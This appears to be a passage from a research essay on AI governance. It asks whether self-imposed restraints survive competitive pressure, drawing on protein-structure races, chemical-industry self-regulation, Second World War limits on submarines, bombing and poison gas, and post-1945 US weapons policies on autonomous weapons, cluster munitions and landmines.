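Rivalry can also lower standards without anyone breaking a rule. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish one gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether scientists do worse work when they expect competition.

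They estimated how important each of 16,215 protein structures would have looked at the start of the project by predicting its later citations from facts already known about the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The structures at the 90th percentile were 60% more likely to have two or more teams racing to solve them. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

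Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. These groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. Hill and Stein treat this difference as the effect of competition, which they estimate shortened the work by over four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

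Designing a drug around a protein's shape generally requires a good structure, and about 35% of structures in the main sample missed a suggested resolution cut-off. Later teams repaired most of the poor work, but usually had to run a new experiment to do it. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

One result fits less well. Structures that actually ended up in a race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that the races visible in the archive measure that fear poorly. This is plausible, but it means their conclusion about quality rests on indirect comparisons.

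They also varied the fear directly in an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that a rival team was almost certainly doing the same work, and others that there was probably no rival. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. But on average, the first group planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. A survey of 8,237 researchers in several other sciences gave broadly similar results. The answers were hypothetical, fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check.

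The rival cut the planned time by about a third but left the list of checks nearly intact. If AI labs respond in the same way, an outsider who sees only that a lab completed its required tests will miss most of the effect of competition, because a test can have the same line in a safety report whether it ran for three days or three weeks.

Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists who came second were nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and that later work cited their papers 21% less. But the 877 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein greatly overestimated both the risk of coming second and how much it would harm them, according to an article quoted by iSchools. This supports Askell and colleagues' suggestion that AI developers misjudge what they would lose by holding back.

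### A voluntary programme without penalties

The chemical industry provides the closest match to a self-imposed bar. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care, promising to improve their environmental and safety practices. At first the programme had no outside inspectors or explicit penalties for members that fell short.

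*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic-release figures that American plants must report to the government. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that industries have difficulty regulating themselves without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

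The result fits Schelling's view that a promise binds only if the promiser loses something by breaking it. It does not prove that joining made companies worse, because those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that also slowed their progress, and a company may have joined because it expected trouble over its pollution. Responsible Care members also committed only to gradual improvement. A clear prohibition, such as a deployment bar, should be easier to check and so harder to neglect quietly. The study is best read as evidence that vague commitments may fail when no one inspects compliance.

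### Treaties in wartime

The stakes in war are much higher than in these studies. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006, *Covenants without the Sword*) examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 to see whether countries that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer enemy civilians. They found no evidence that these countries did, even among democracies or when both sides had joined the treaty. Strategy predicted the killing much better. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas and when they had expansive aims.

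Morrow (2007) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* He scored how well each side in twentieth-century wars obeyed the rules, separately for issues including poison gas, prisoners, fighting at sea and the treatment of civilians. Each side's conduct tended to match its enemy's, especially where both had ratified the relevant treaty. Among democracies, ratification was also associated with better conduct.

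The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Valentino and colleagues counted dead civilians. In Morrow's data, the protection of civilians was among the worst-kept rules, while the ban on poison gas was among the best-kept. A count of civilian deaths would not reflect any success that treaties had elsewhere, and a few enormous campaigns can dominate the total.

Valentino and colleagues asked only whether treaty members behaved better on average, while Morrow also asked whether a treaty tied one side's behaviour to the other's. A treaty can link the two sides' behaviour without improving the average. Suppose that in ten wars without a treaty, each side breaks a rule half the time, regardless of what its enemy does. In ten wars with a treaty, both sides keep the rule in five and both break it in the other five. The violation rate is 50% in each group, so comparing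 averages shows no benefit. But the treaty has made each side's restraint depend on the other's, which helps if both begin by complying and makes things worse if one begins with an atrocity.

Morrow's explanation for the differences between issues bears on deployment bars. A government can decide centrally whether to use gas, and its enemy will know who is responsible. Thousands of soldiers decide how to treat prisoners, so an enemy cannot easily tell whether abuse is government policy or a crime by a few soldiers, and retaliation may punish a government that was trying to comply. Releasing an AI model or fielding a new weapon is more like using gas, since a few people decide and others can usually see the result. Deployment bars should therefore be easier to sustain between rivals than rules about the everyday conduct of a large organisation.

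Neither study can separate the effect of a treaty from the reasons governments join it. Governments that already intend to behave well may be more likely to ratify, which would make treaties look more effective than they are. Two enemies may also behave alike because the war is bitter, without either responding to the other. The Second World War has a large influence on any such data because it involved many pairs of enemies.

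In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) studied wars between states since 1816 and found that governments were more likely to target civilians when they were stuck in a costly war of attrition or wanted to annex the land where the civilians lived. He argues that leaders who expected a quick victory grow desperate in a war of attrition and turn to methods they had avoided, hoping to win or to save their own soldiers. Democracies were no more restrained than other states, and in wars of attrition they appeared somewhat more likely to target civilians, perhaps because their leaders feared how voters would react to mounting losses.

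This fits the prediction that a bar can end when breaking it suddenly becomes more valuable, even if the same people remain in charge. But part of the pattern may arise because governments have more time to commit atrocities in a long war, and because attacks on civilians may themselves prolong a war by hardening the enemy's resolve. Downes also had to infer desperation largely from the kind of war a state was fighting.

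Public fear may push in the same direction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They may have thought that a technology this powerful should not be left to an enemy. However, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The survey recorded opinions rather than reactions to defeats or casualties, but it gives little reason to assume that a frightened public would insist on keeping a bar on military AI.

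All three studies of war concern rules that states share or have agreed with one another, not rules that an army sets for itself. An army that breaks its own rule has no treaty partner that might retaliate, which suggests that such a rule would be weaker. But it may also have advantages that a treaty lacks, since the army chose the rule, may have trained its officers to follow it and may think it serves a military purpose. If Morrow is right about reciprocity, whether the rule survives depends largely on whether the enemy knows about it and can see that the army is following it, because the enemy can't reciprocate restraint that is kept secret.

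## Submarines, city bombing and poison gas in the Second World War

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War with limits on submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. The first limit broke down within weeks and the second within about a year, but neither country ever used gas against the other's forces. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, used this contrast to ask why some limits survive. The same two countries were fighting the same war, so the stakes cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Statistical studies of wartime compliance lack this advantage because they have to compare wars that differ in many ways. Before the war, people had condemned all three methods as inhumane, and military planners thought all three would be useful.

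Treaties limited the use of submarines and gas, though the United States had signed the gas treaty without ratifying it. The limit on bombing was national policy, based on an exchange of promises. No court could enforce any of these limits during the war. According to a transcript from Harvard Law School, a defence lawyer at the Nuremberg trials noted that the London treaty of 1930, which set out the submarine rules, had dropped an earlier plan to prosecute people who broke them. The main penalties were therefore retaliation by the enemy and the anger of neutral countries.

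| Limit and country | Kind of rule | Who could set it aside | How long it lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, Germany | Treaty | Hitler | About six weeks for British ships, less than a year for neutral ships near Britain | Narrowed, then evaded |
| Submarines, Britain | Treaty | War Cabinet | About eight months | Narrowed |
| Submarines, United States | Treaty | President | Less than five hours after Japan attacked | Evaded |
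| City bombing, Britain | National policy | War Cabinet | About eight months in full | Narrowed, then evaded |
| City bombing, Germany | National policy | Hitler | About a year against Britain | Repealed |
| Gas, Britain and Germany | Treaty | War Cabinet; Hitler | The whole war | Kept |
| Gas, United States | National policy | President | The whole war | Kept |

### Submarines

The major naval powers reaffirmed in the London Protocol of 1936 that a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Complying was dangerous because the submarine had to surface, where aircraft and armed ships could attack it.

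Hitler at first ordered his navy to follow the rules strictly. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign in the First World War had helped bring in the United States, and he hoped to avoid fighting Britain or America this time. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 sank the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The captain said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser. Hitler and the head of his navy were convinced that no German submarine could have done it, while Britain called the attack deliberate and took countermeasures.

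Germany then loosened the rule in steps:

- In late September, submarines could sink ships that used their radios when stopped, on the grounds that a ship reporting a submarine was helping the British navy.
- In early October, they could attack darkened ships near Britain, which were hard to tell from warships at night.
- In mid-October, they could attack enemy merchant ships without warning. Britain was arming these ships, and had announced on 1 October that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible.
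- In August 1940, Germany declared a zone around Britain in which they could sink almost any ship, including neutral ones.

The first three reasons were partly true. The Nuremberg judges declined to convict Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they treated the sinking of neutral ships in declared zones as a breach of the Protocol. They also rejected his defence that rescuing crews had become too dangerous. Under the Protocol, a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship pass. The judgment is available from PHDN, a French history website.

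The German navy also considered breaking the rule in secret. In September 1939 a staff paper suggested giving "silent approval" for attacks on darkened ships if captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz testified that a staff officer had written the paper and that the navy never issued such an order, though Legro notes that one of Dönitz's biographers thought this was official policy.

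Britain kept to the rule longer. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* about 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. The captain reported that he had considered himself bound by international law, even though the *Bremen* was carrying troops and he could lawfully have sunk it. But on 8 May 1940 the Admiralty announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

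The United States went to war in 1917 partly over unrestricted submarine warfare and condemned it for the next two decades. On 7 December 1941, less than five hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, the head of the navy ordered his forces to "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare" (HistoryNet, *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the naval officer Joel Holwitt). Admiral Thomas Hart had given a similar order hours earlier. Navy Reads (2016) reports Holwitt's view that officers purposely kept civilians out of the decision.

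Holwitt argues that Pearl Harbor was not the only cause, though the speed suggests a reaction to the attack, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*. American planners had been preparing for years for war with Japan, an island country that depended on imports. If Holwitt is right, naval officers had largely given up on the rule before it came under open pressure. An outsider who relied on American statements about freedom of the seas would have expected them to still support it.

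In written evidence to the Nuremberg tribunal, the American admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific. The judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because his enemies had broken the same rules. They cited Nimitz's evidence and the British order about the Skagerrak, as PHDN's text of the judgment shows.

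### City bombing

On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the governments at war to promise not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, on condition that their opponents did the same. Each government could therefore drop the promise if it claimed that an opponent had broken it, and such a claim was easy to make because nobody had settled what made a city "defended". Germany bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam the following May, and historians still disagree about whether those attacks fell within the rules.

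Britain's first instructions allowed bomber crews to attack only clearly military targets, such as warships, where they were unlikely to kill civilians. Over German towns they mostly dropped leaflets. Britain showed this restraint partly because it was convenient. On 7 May 1940 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany had the stronger air force. So for much of its first eight months, the rule may not have stopped Britain from doing anything it wanted to do.

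Germany invaded France and the Low Countries on 10 May, and Churchill became prime minister the same day. On the night of 11 May, British aircraft bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly without the Cabinet's approval. On 15 May the War Cabinet authorised attacks on the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The Cabinet could argue that the railways and oil plants there were military targets, that the attacks would help France, and that Germany had just bombed Rotterdam. The sudden rise in the temptation to bomb probably mattered more than the change of prime minister, since Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing eight days earlier.

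Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had acted rashly, or that the British air force had acted on its own. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and bombed the city, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London and sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. But Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day, and the reprisals that followed ended restraint on both sides. In early September Hitler publicly threatened to destroy British cities, and his air force began its long bombing campaign against London.

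Churchill justified the Berlin raid as retaliation, and he may have believed that the attack on London was deliberate. However, he had asked in July about being able to bomb Berlin from 1 September, and a raid by twelve aircraft did not look like a major change of German policy. Legro also mentions a claim that Britain knew of Hitler's ban from intercepted messages, but it rests on one uncorroborated interview. Another theory is that Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from Britain's airfields, but the British fighter force was not yet in serious trouble on 24 August.

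The later steps depended less on what Germany had done. In December 1940 Britain bombed the centre of Mannheim in reprisal for the destruction of Coventry. In August 1941 the Butt report, an official study, found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. Crews who could not find a factory in the dark could not follow a rule against bombing the houses around it, so Britain had to give up either the rule or the bombing campaign. A directive of February 1942 made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main object of attack. Ministers continued to tell Parliament that the bombers were aiming at military and industrial targets, although they had privately abandoned that limit.

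### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, and Britain and Germany promised each other at the start of the war not to use it first. Britain came close to abandoning this promise in the summer of 1940. On 15 June the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying gas from aircraft on German troops as they landed on British beaches, even if Germany had not used it first.

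The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay date July 6 1944* quotes objections from official files to Dill's proposal to use gas first. The director of home defence replied that Britain would throw away the moral advantage of keeping its pledges for "a minor tactical surprise", and that German retaliation would do great harm to a crowded island. Dill's own chief of staff, Major General Henderson, wrote that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". Churchill sided with Dill, writing on 30 June that Britain would not need to wait for Germany to use gas. Britain eventually prepared twelve squadrons to attack the beaches.

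By 28 September his instruction had changed to "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes this and proposes targets in case Germany used gas during an invasion, starting with troops on the landing beaches. Waiting for Germany to use gas first would delay a British reply. Aircraft could load gas bombs almost at once, but fitting spraying equipment would take about 12 hours. Germany never invaded, so nobody can know whether Britain would have waited.

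Churchill returned to the subject on 6 July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and he feared that larger rockets would follow. He asked his military advisers for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether Britain would benefit from using gas, mainly mustard gas, against German cities. He would consider it only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He thought it absurd to bring morality into it, because what counted as forbidden was "simply a question of fashion". He argued that everyone had used gas in the last war, and that since everyone now bombed cities, which people had once regarded as forbidden, the limit on gas could be dropped too.

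Churchill's advisers identified about 60 German cities as possible targets, and his scientific adviser calculated that Britain had enough mustard gas to contaminate 900 square miles. But the advisers recommended against using it. According to American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), they argued that gas would take aircraft away from more effective bombing, would not be decisive, and would probably bring retaliation against Britain and perhaps against prisoners of war. Churchill was not convinced but gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

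The advisers were more hopeful about anthrax, which they thought might have a major effect on the war. Britain depended on American supplies and would not have had enough until well into 1945, so the limit on biological weapons was never tested in the same way.

Unknown to Churchill, German chemists had discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which were far more poisonous than mustard gas and which the Allies did not have. Several of Hitler's closest associates urged him to use them. According to von Hippel (2022), Hitler discussed chemical weapons in May 1943 with Otto Ambros, a chemist who had helped develop sarin. Ambros told him that the Allies also knew about tabun and could produce more of it than Germany could. Ambros was wrong, and may have been misled by American scientific journals, which had stopped publishing work on certain chemicals because censors wanted to hide research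 on the insecticide DDT.

Accidents could also have started a gas war. Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge in 1939 and killed several Germans, but the German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas killed at least 83 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians. The Allies tried to keep the disaster secret rather than use it to accuse Germany or justify using gas themselves. As Germany collapsed in 1945, its army used scarce transport to move chemical weapons away from the advancing Allies, to avoid giving them a pretext to use gas.

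The limit was less secure on the American side. Roosevelt had announced in June 1943 that the United States would use gas only if its enemies used it first. After heavy losses on Pacific islands, George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wanted to use it against Japanese troops, and General Douglas MacArthur saw no reason not to use it on Japan itself. By mid-1945 Germany had surrendered, and the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, compared with Japan's 7,500. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied to Marshall that Roosevelt had ruled out using gas first. Marshall apparently never took his plan to the new president, Harry Truman, and the war ended before the planned invasion of Japan.

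### Why gas was different

Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas*, attributes restraint in using gas entirely to fear of retaliation. That fear explains a good deal. Churchill thought Germany had held back only because it feared Britain's reply. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, where their opponents could not retaliate with gas, and the Nazis used it to murder Jews, who had no means of retaliating. Fear of retaliation also fits the theory of repeated games, although Hitler's fear rested partly on a mistaken belief about what weapons the other side had.

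The threat of retaliation explains bombing much less well. Britain attacked the Ruhr even though it expected Germany to be able to reply in force, and Germany held back for three months despite having every excuse to respond. The threat also doesn't explain American restraint with gas in 1945, when Japan could do little to retaliate against American troops, though army planners expected some reprisals against civilians in China and Korea. With submarines, Germany worried more about provoking the United States than about British retaliation, and that worry delayed the worst attacks but did not prevent them.

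The submarine record fits better with military usefulness. Japan depended on shipping, so the United States had much to gain by ignoring the rule, whereas British submarines had few merchant ships to attack because Britain's surface fleet had already driven most German ones from the sea. Gas was awkward to transport, slowed attacking armies and competed with explosives for space on aircraft. But commanders could misjudge what was useful. British air force intelligence, largely through wishful thinking, reported that bombing was badly damaging German morale. Germany could achieve little by breaking the rules early, because it started the war with only 26 ocean-going submarines when Dönitz thought he needed 300. If usefulness explains these decisions, it has to mean what officers believed would work.

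Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, puts more weight on the stigma attached to gas. Governments had treated gas as a special kind of weapon since the Hague conference of 1899, so anyone who wanted to use it had to overcome objections that did not apply to shells or fire bombs. The replies to Dill, Roosevelt's pledge and Leahy's protests all reflect this stigma. After the battle of Tarawa in late 1943, about three quarters of Americans still opposed using gas first, though support for using it had risen to nearly 40% by mid-1945.

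Lewis replies, correctly, that moral arguments played no part in the British report of July 1944, but Churchill had told his advisers to leave them out. Officers with moral objections would have had to present them as practical ones, so we cannot tell from the report whether anyone had such objections. A greater problem for the taboo explanation is that people had also condemned unrestricted submarine attacks and the bombing of civilians, yet both became routine. One possible answer is that the ban on gas covered every use, whereas submarines and bombers were acceptable against some targets, so governments could widen the list a little at a time. There were fewer such steps for gas, though Britain worried in 1944 that using white phosphorus against troops might break the Protocol, and the American commander, Dwight Eisenhower, used it anyway.

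### What the services wanted to do

Legro argues that each country's restraint depended on how its armed forces believed they should fight. A service that has trained and equipped itself for a method will look for reasons to use it, treat the enemy's accidents as provocations and tell political leaders that escalation would work. But one that dislikes the method will give the enemy the benefit of the doubt.

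German submarine crews had trained to attack merchant shipping and were not told the procedure for sparing civilians until the eve of war. The British navy considered battleships decisive and submarines a weapon for weaker countries. Since the First World War, the British air force had organised itself around bombing the enemy's homeland. Its first long-serving chief, Hugh Trenchard, believed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one, and he kept officers who agreed with him. The German air force put more effort into supporting the army. In both countries, soldiers disliked gas because it complicated operations and brought civilian chemists into their affairs.

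This accounts for reactions that the other explanations leave puzzling. Germany shrugged off raids on its own towns, Britain seized on a small accident over London, and both tried to play down deaths from gas. Legro compares four theories across seven cases and finds that culture fits all seven, while the traditional view that armed forces generally favour escalation fits three. However, he chose the cases and judged the fit himself, and he did not score the taboo as a rival explanation.

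A common objection to such explanations is that a service's habits may only reflect its country's position. Britain was an island with a powerful surface fleet and no easy way to fight on the continent, so it had good reasons to prefer bombers to submarines. Legro answers that Britain's main expected enemy until the late 1930s was Japan, which was very vulnerable to a submarine blockade, and that the British navy never seriously considered one. This reply is reasonable for submarines but applies less to bombers. The historian Williamson Murray also disputes the facts, arguing that the German air force did emphasise strategic bombing before the war, which would make its restraint in 1940 harder to attribute to culture.

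The American submarine campaign is a more serious problem for Legro's argument. He says that the United States, like Britain, neglected the submarine between the wars, yet its navy dropped the treaty rule faster than Germany's did. Its planners may have changed their minds during 1941, but in that case expected usefulness changed the culture. Dill's support for gas is also awkward for Legro, since Dill led the service that supposedly disliked it. His staff's resistance supports Legro, but Dill had the prime minister on his side, and an invasion might have decided the matter in their favour.

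Military culture seems to explain when each side escalated better than how far it eventually went. The British navy observed the submarine rules for about seven months longer than the German navy, and the German air force ignored British raids for three months, but each eventually did what the other side was doing. Gas was the only case in which a service's dislike of a weapon lasted for the whole war. Fear of retaliation and public disgust also discouraged the use of gas, so we cannot conclude from this case that the dislike alone would have been enough to prevent it.

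## Weapons reviews and policy limits since 1945

Since 1945 some armed forces have set up permanent reviews that new weapons must pass, and governments have announced their own limits on particular weapons. These rules are more like an AI lab's release conditions than the wartime treaties were, because the organisation that wants the weapon usually writes the rule, judges whether the weapon meets it and can change it.

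### Legal reviews of new weapons

Before an army buys or uses a weapon, a legal weapons review checks whether its use would be lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to carry out a review in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any new weapon. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how nine countries conduct these reviews. One is the United States, which never ratified the Protocol but has required its own reviews since 1974.

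Procedures vary, but a review generally goes like this:

1. The office that wants the weapon tells the lawyers what it is for, how it works and what tests have shown about its accuracy and the injuries it causes.
2. The lawyers check whether a treaty bans it outright, as treaties ban poison gas.
3. If no treaty does, they ask whether it would cause suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.
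4. They approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns. If the design changes, they may have to look again.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon consider its intended use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it. In the United States, each service's own lawyers generally review its weapons, so they work for the organisation that wants to buy them.

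Article 36 requires a government to determine whether a weapon is legal, but it does not specify who should decide or require the government to publish the result. Under American policy, a military service should not acquire a weapon that fails its review, though the developer can change the design and try again. Governments rarely publish reviews, and a lawyer who talks an engineer out of an idea at an early meeting may leave no record. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often reviews have stopped a weapon that an army wanted.

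Most governments do not seem to review weapons themselves. A lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimated that 15 to 20 states were known to do so, when 174 had ratified the Protocol. In the mid-2000s, only nine states were known to have formal, full-time programmes. According to the ICRC, many others rely on the manufacturer's information and on other countries' reviews. This is a poor record for a binding duty that takes little more than some lawyers' time, probably because other states can't easily see whether a government has done a review.

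### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The United States has an additional procedure for weapons that choose their own targets. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) recounts that Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The directive sets out who has to approve such a weapon and what they have to check first. It does not ban these weapons, although people often describe it as a ban on "killer robots".

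The 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. Among other things, they have to verify that:

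- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask for instructions;
- realistic tests have covered what an enemy might do to confuse it;
- lawyers have completed a review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack are also exempt if they fire at objects such as missiles, as are similar systems that protect drones. The directive does not cover cyberweapons or mines.

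In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. On paper, the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply even if the waiver is granted.

The 2023 revision added a working group to advise on reviews and clarified the wording. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

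It is unclear whether the procedure has ever held back a weapon. The Pentagon once stated that no system had been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or that those that did had received waivers. By September 2023 a spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the bar had been untested or waived during its first decade.

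Congress has since demanded more information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists requirements to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to report annually, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to disclose any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress can't veto a waiver under this rule, but a deputy secretary who grants one must now explain it to the legislators who control the budget.

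The directive came under pressure in June 2026, a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and says competitors are fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It also calls for rigorous testing, so the new rule will not necessarily be weaker. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried about any revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or reduce human judgement, and asked what would offset those risks. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was less concerned. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted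 the military to want weapons that work reliably.

The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It has, however, moved quickly on the weapons themselves. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an internal memo of 30 November set a target of October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, with a nominee for commander due by 7 January.

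Congress may limit the Pentagon's control over the rule. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If both happened, the law could still require every test while the office had too few people to run them properly.

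The rule also allows more than officials suggest. A defence official assured NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions, but the directive allows officials to approve weapons that the Congressional Research Service calls "human out of the loop". The assurance therefore rests on current practice, which the Pentagon can change without breaking its own rule.

### Cluster munitions and the 1% promise

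A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. In July 2008, shortly after more than 100 countries agreed on a treaty banning most of these weapons, Defense Secretary Robert Gates promised that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their small bombs unexploded.

The ten-year delay was meant to give the services time to buy replacements, but it also left Gates's successors to carry out his promise. By 2017 the services did not have enough weapons that met the standard. That November the deputy secretary, Patrick Shanahan, dropped the deadline and let commanders approve the use of older stock until there were enough replacements. The Pentagon had repealed the bar about a year before it would have taken full effect. American forces had hardly used cluster munitions since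 the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so no battle forced the decision. The generals wanted to keep the weapons for a possible large war, such as one in Korea.

A similar 1% limit that Congress had put on exports lasted longer. By July 2023 Ukraine was running out of ordinary artillery shells, and President Biden used a legal power to waive the limit on national security grounds. The Pentagon said it would send only shells with a failure rate of 2.35% or less, while critics pointed to older tests that had found 14% or more. A common type of shell holds 72 bomblets, so 1,000 shells would leave about 720 unexploded at a 1% failure rate, 1,700 at 2.35% and 10,000 at 14%.

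Biden waived the statutory limit again for later shipments. His case was fairly strong, because Ukraine had asked for the shells, would fire them on its own territory and promised to record where it used them, and Russia was already using cluster munitions there. The Pentagon had dropped its promise through an internal memo, but to waive the statute, Biden had to publicly invoke a special power and defend his decision to Congress, and the statute continued to apply to other countries.

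### American landmine policy

The US limit on antipersonnel mines has changed direction more often than any other. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans these mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The United States never joined, but successive presidents set their own limits.

| Year | President | Change | Effect on the earlier limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Clinton | Aimed to stop using antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003, and to join the treaty by 2006 if the military found alternatives | First limit of this kind |
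| 2004 | Bush | Gave up the aim of joining, but promised to stop using mines that stay active indefinitely after 2010 | Repealed and partly replaced |
| 2014 | Obama | Stopped buying antipersonnel mines and ruled out using them outside Korea | Tightened |
| 2020 | Trump | Allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere | Repealed |
| 2022 | Biden | Brought back the Korea-only limit | Restored |
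| 2024 | Biden | Sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine | Waived |
| 2025 | Trump | Removed the Korea-only limit again | Repealed |

Biden's decision to send mines to Ukraine fits the theory of time inconsistency well. He had restored the limit on mines himself. In late 2024, as Russian infantry advanced, he made what the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls a "limited exception" to his rule against transfers.

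Competitive and wartime pressure does not explain the landmine repeals well. All three came under a president from a different party than the one who had set the policy. American forces had used almost no antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, so none of the repeals met a need that troops had recently faced. Both Trump administrations said that the world had become more dangerous, which was reasonable in 2020 and more so in 2025. But Biden tightened the policy in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. A president's view of landmines seems to have mattered more than how threatened the country was.

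Hegseth's memo of 2 December 2025 rescinded the earlier rules on mines, ordered a new policy within 90 days and set interim rules to apply until he signed it (Department of War, 2025). Mines are no longer subject to any "express geographic limitations". Senior regional commanders can approve them in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and tell the secretary afterwards. Hegseth closed by saying he was confident that commanders could "properly determine" when mines were necessary. That sentence repeats, almost word for word, one from Mark Esper's 2020 memo, quoted in The Washington Times (2020).

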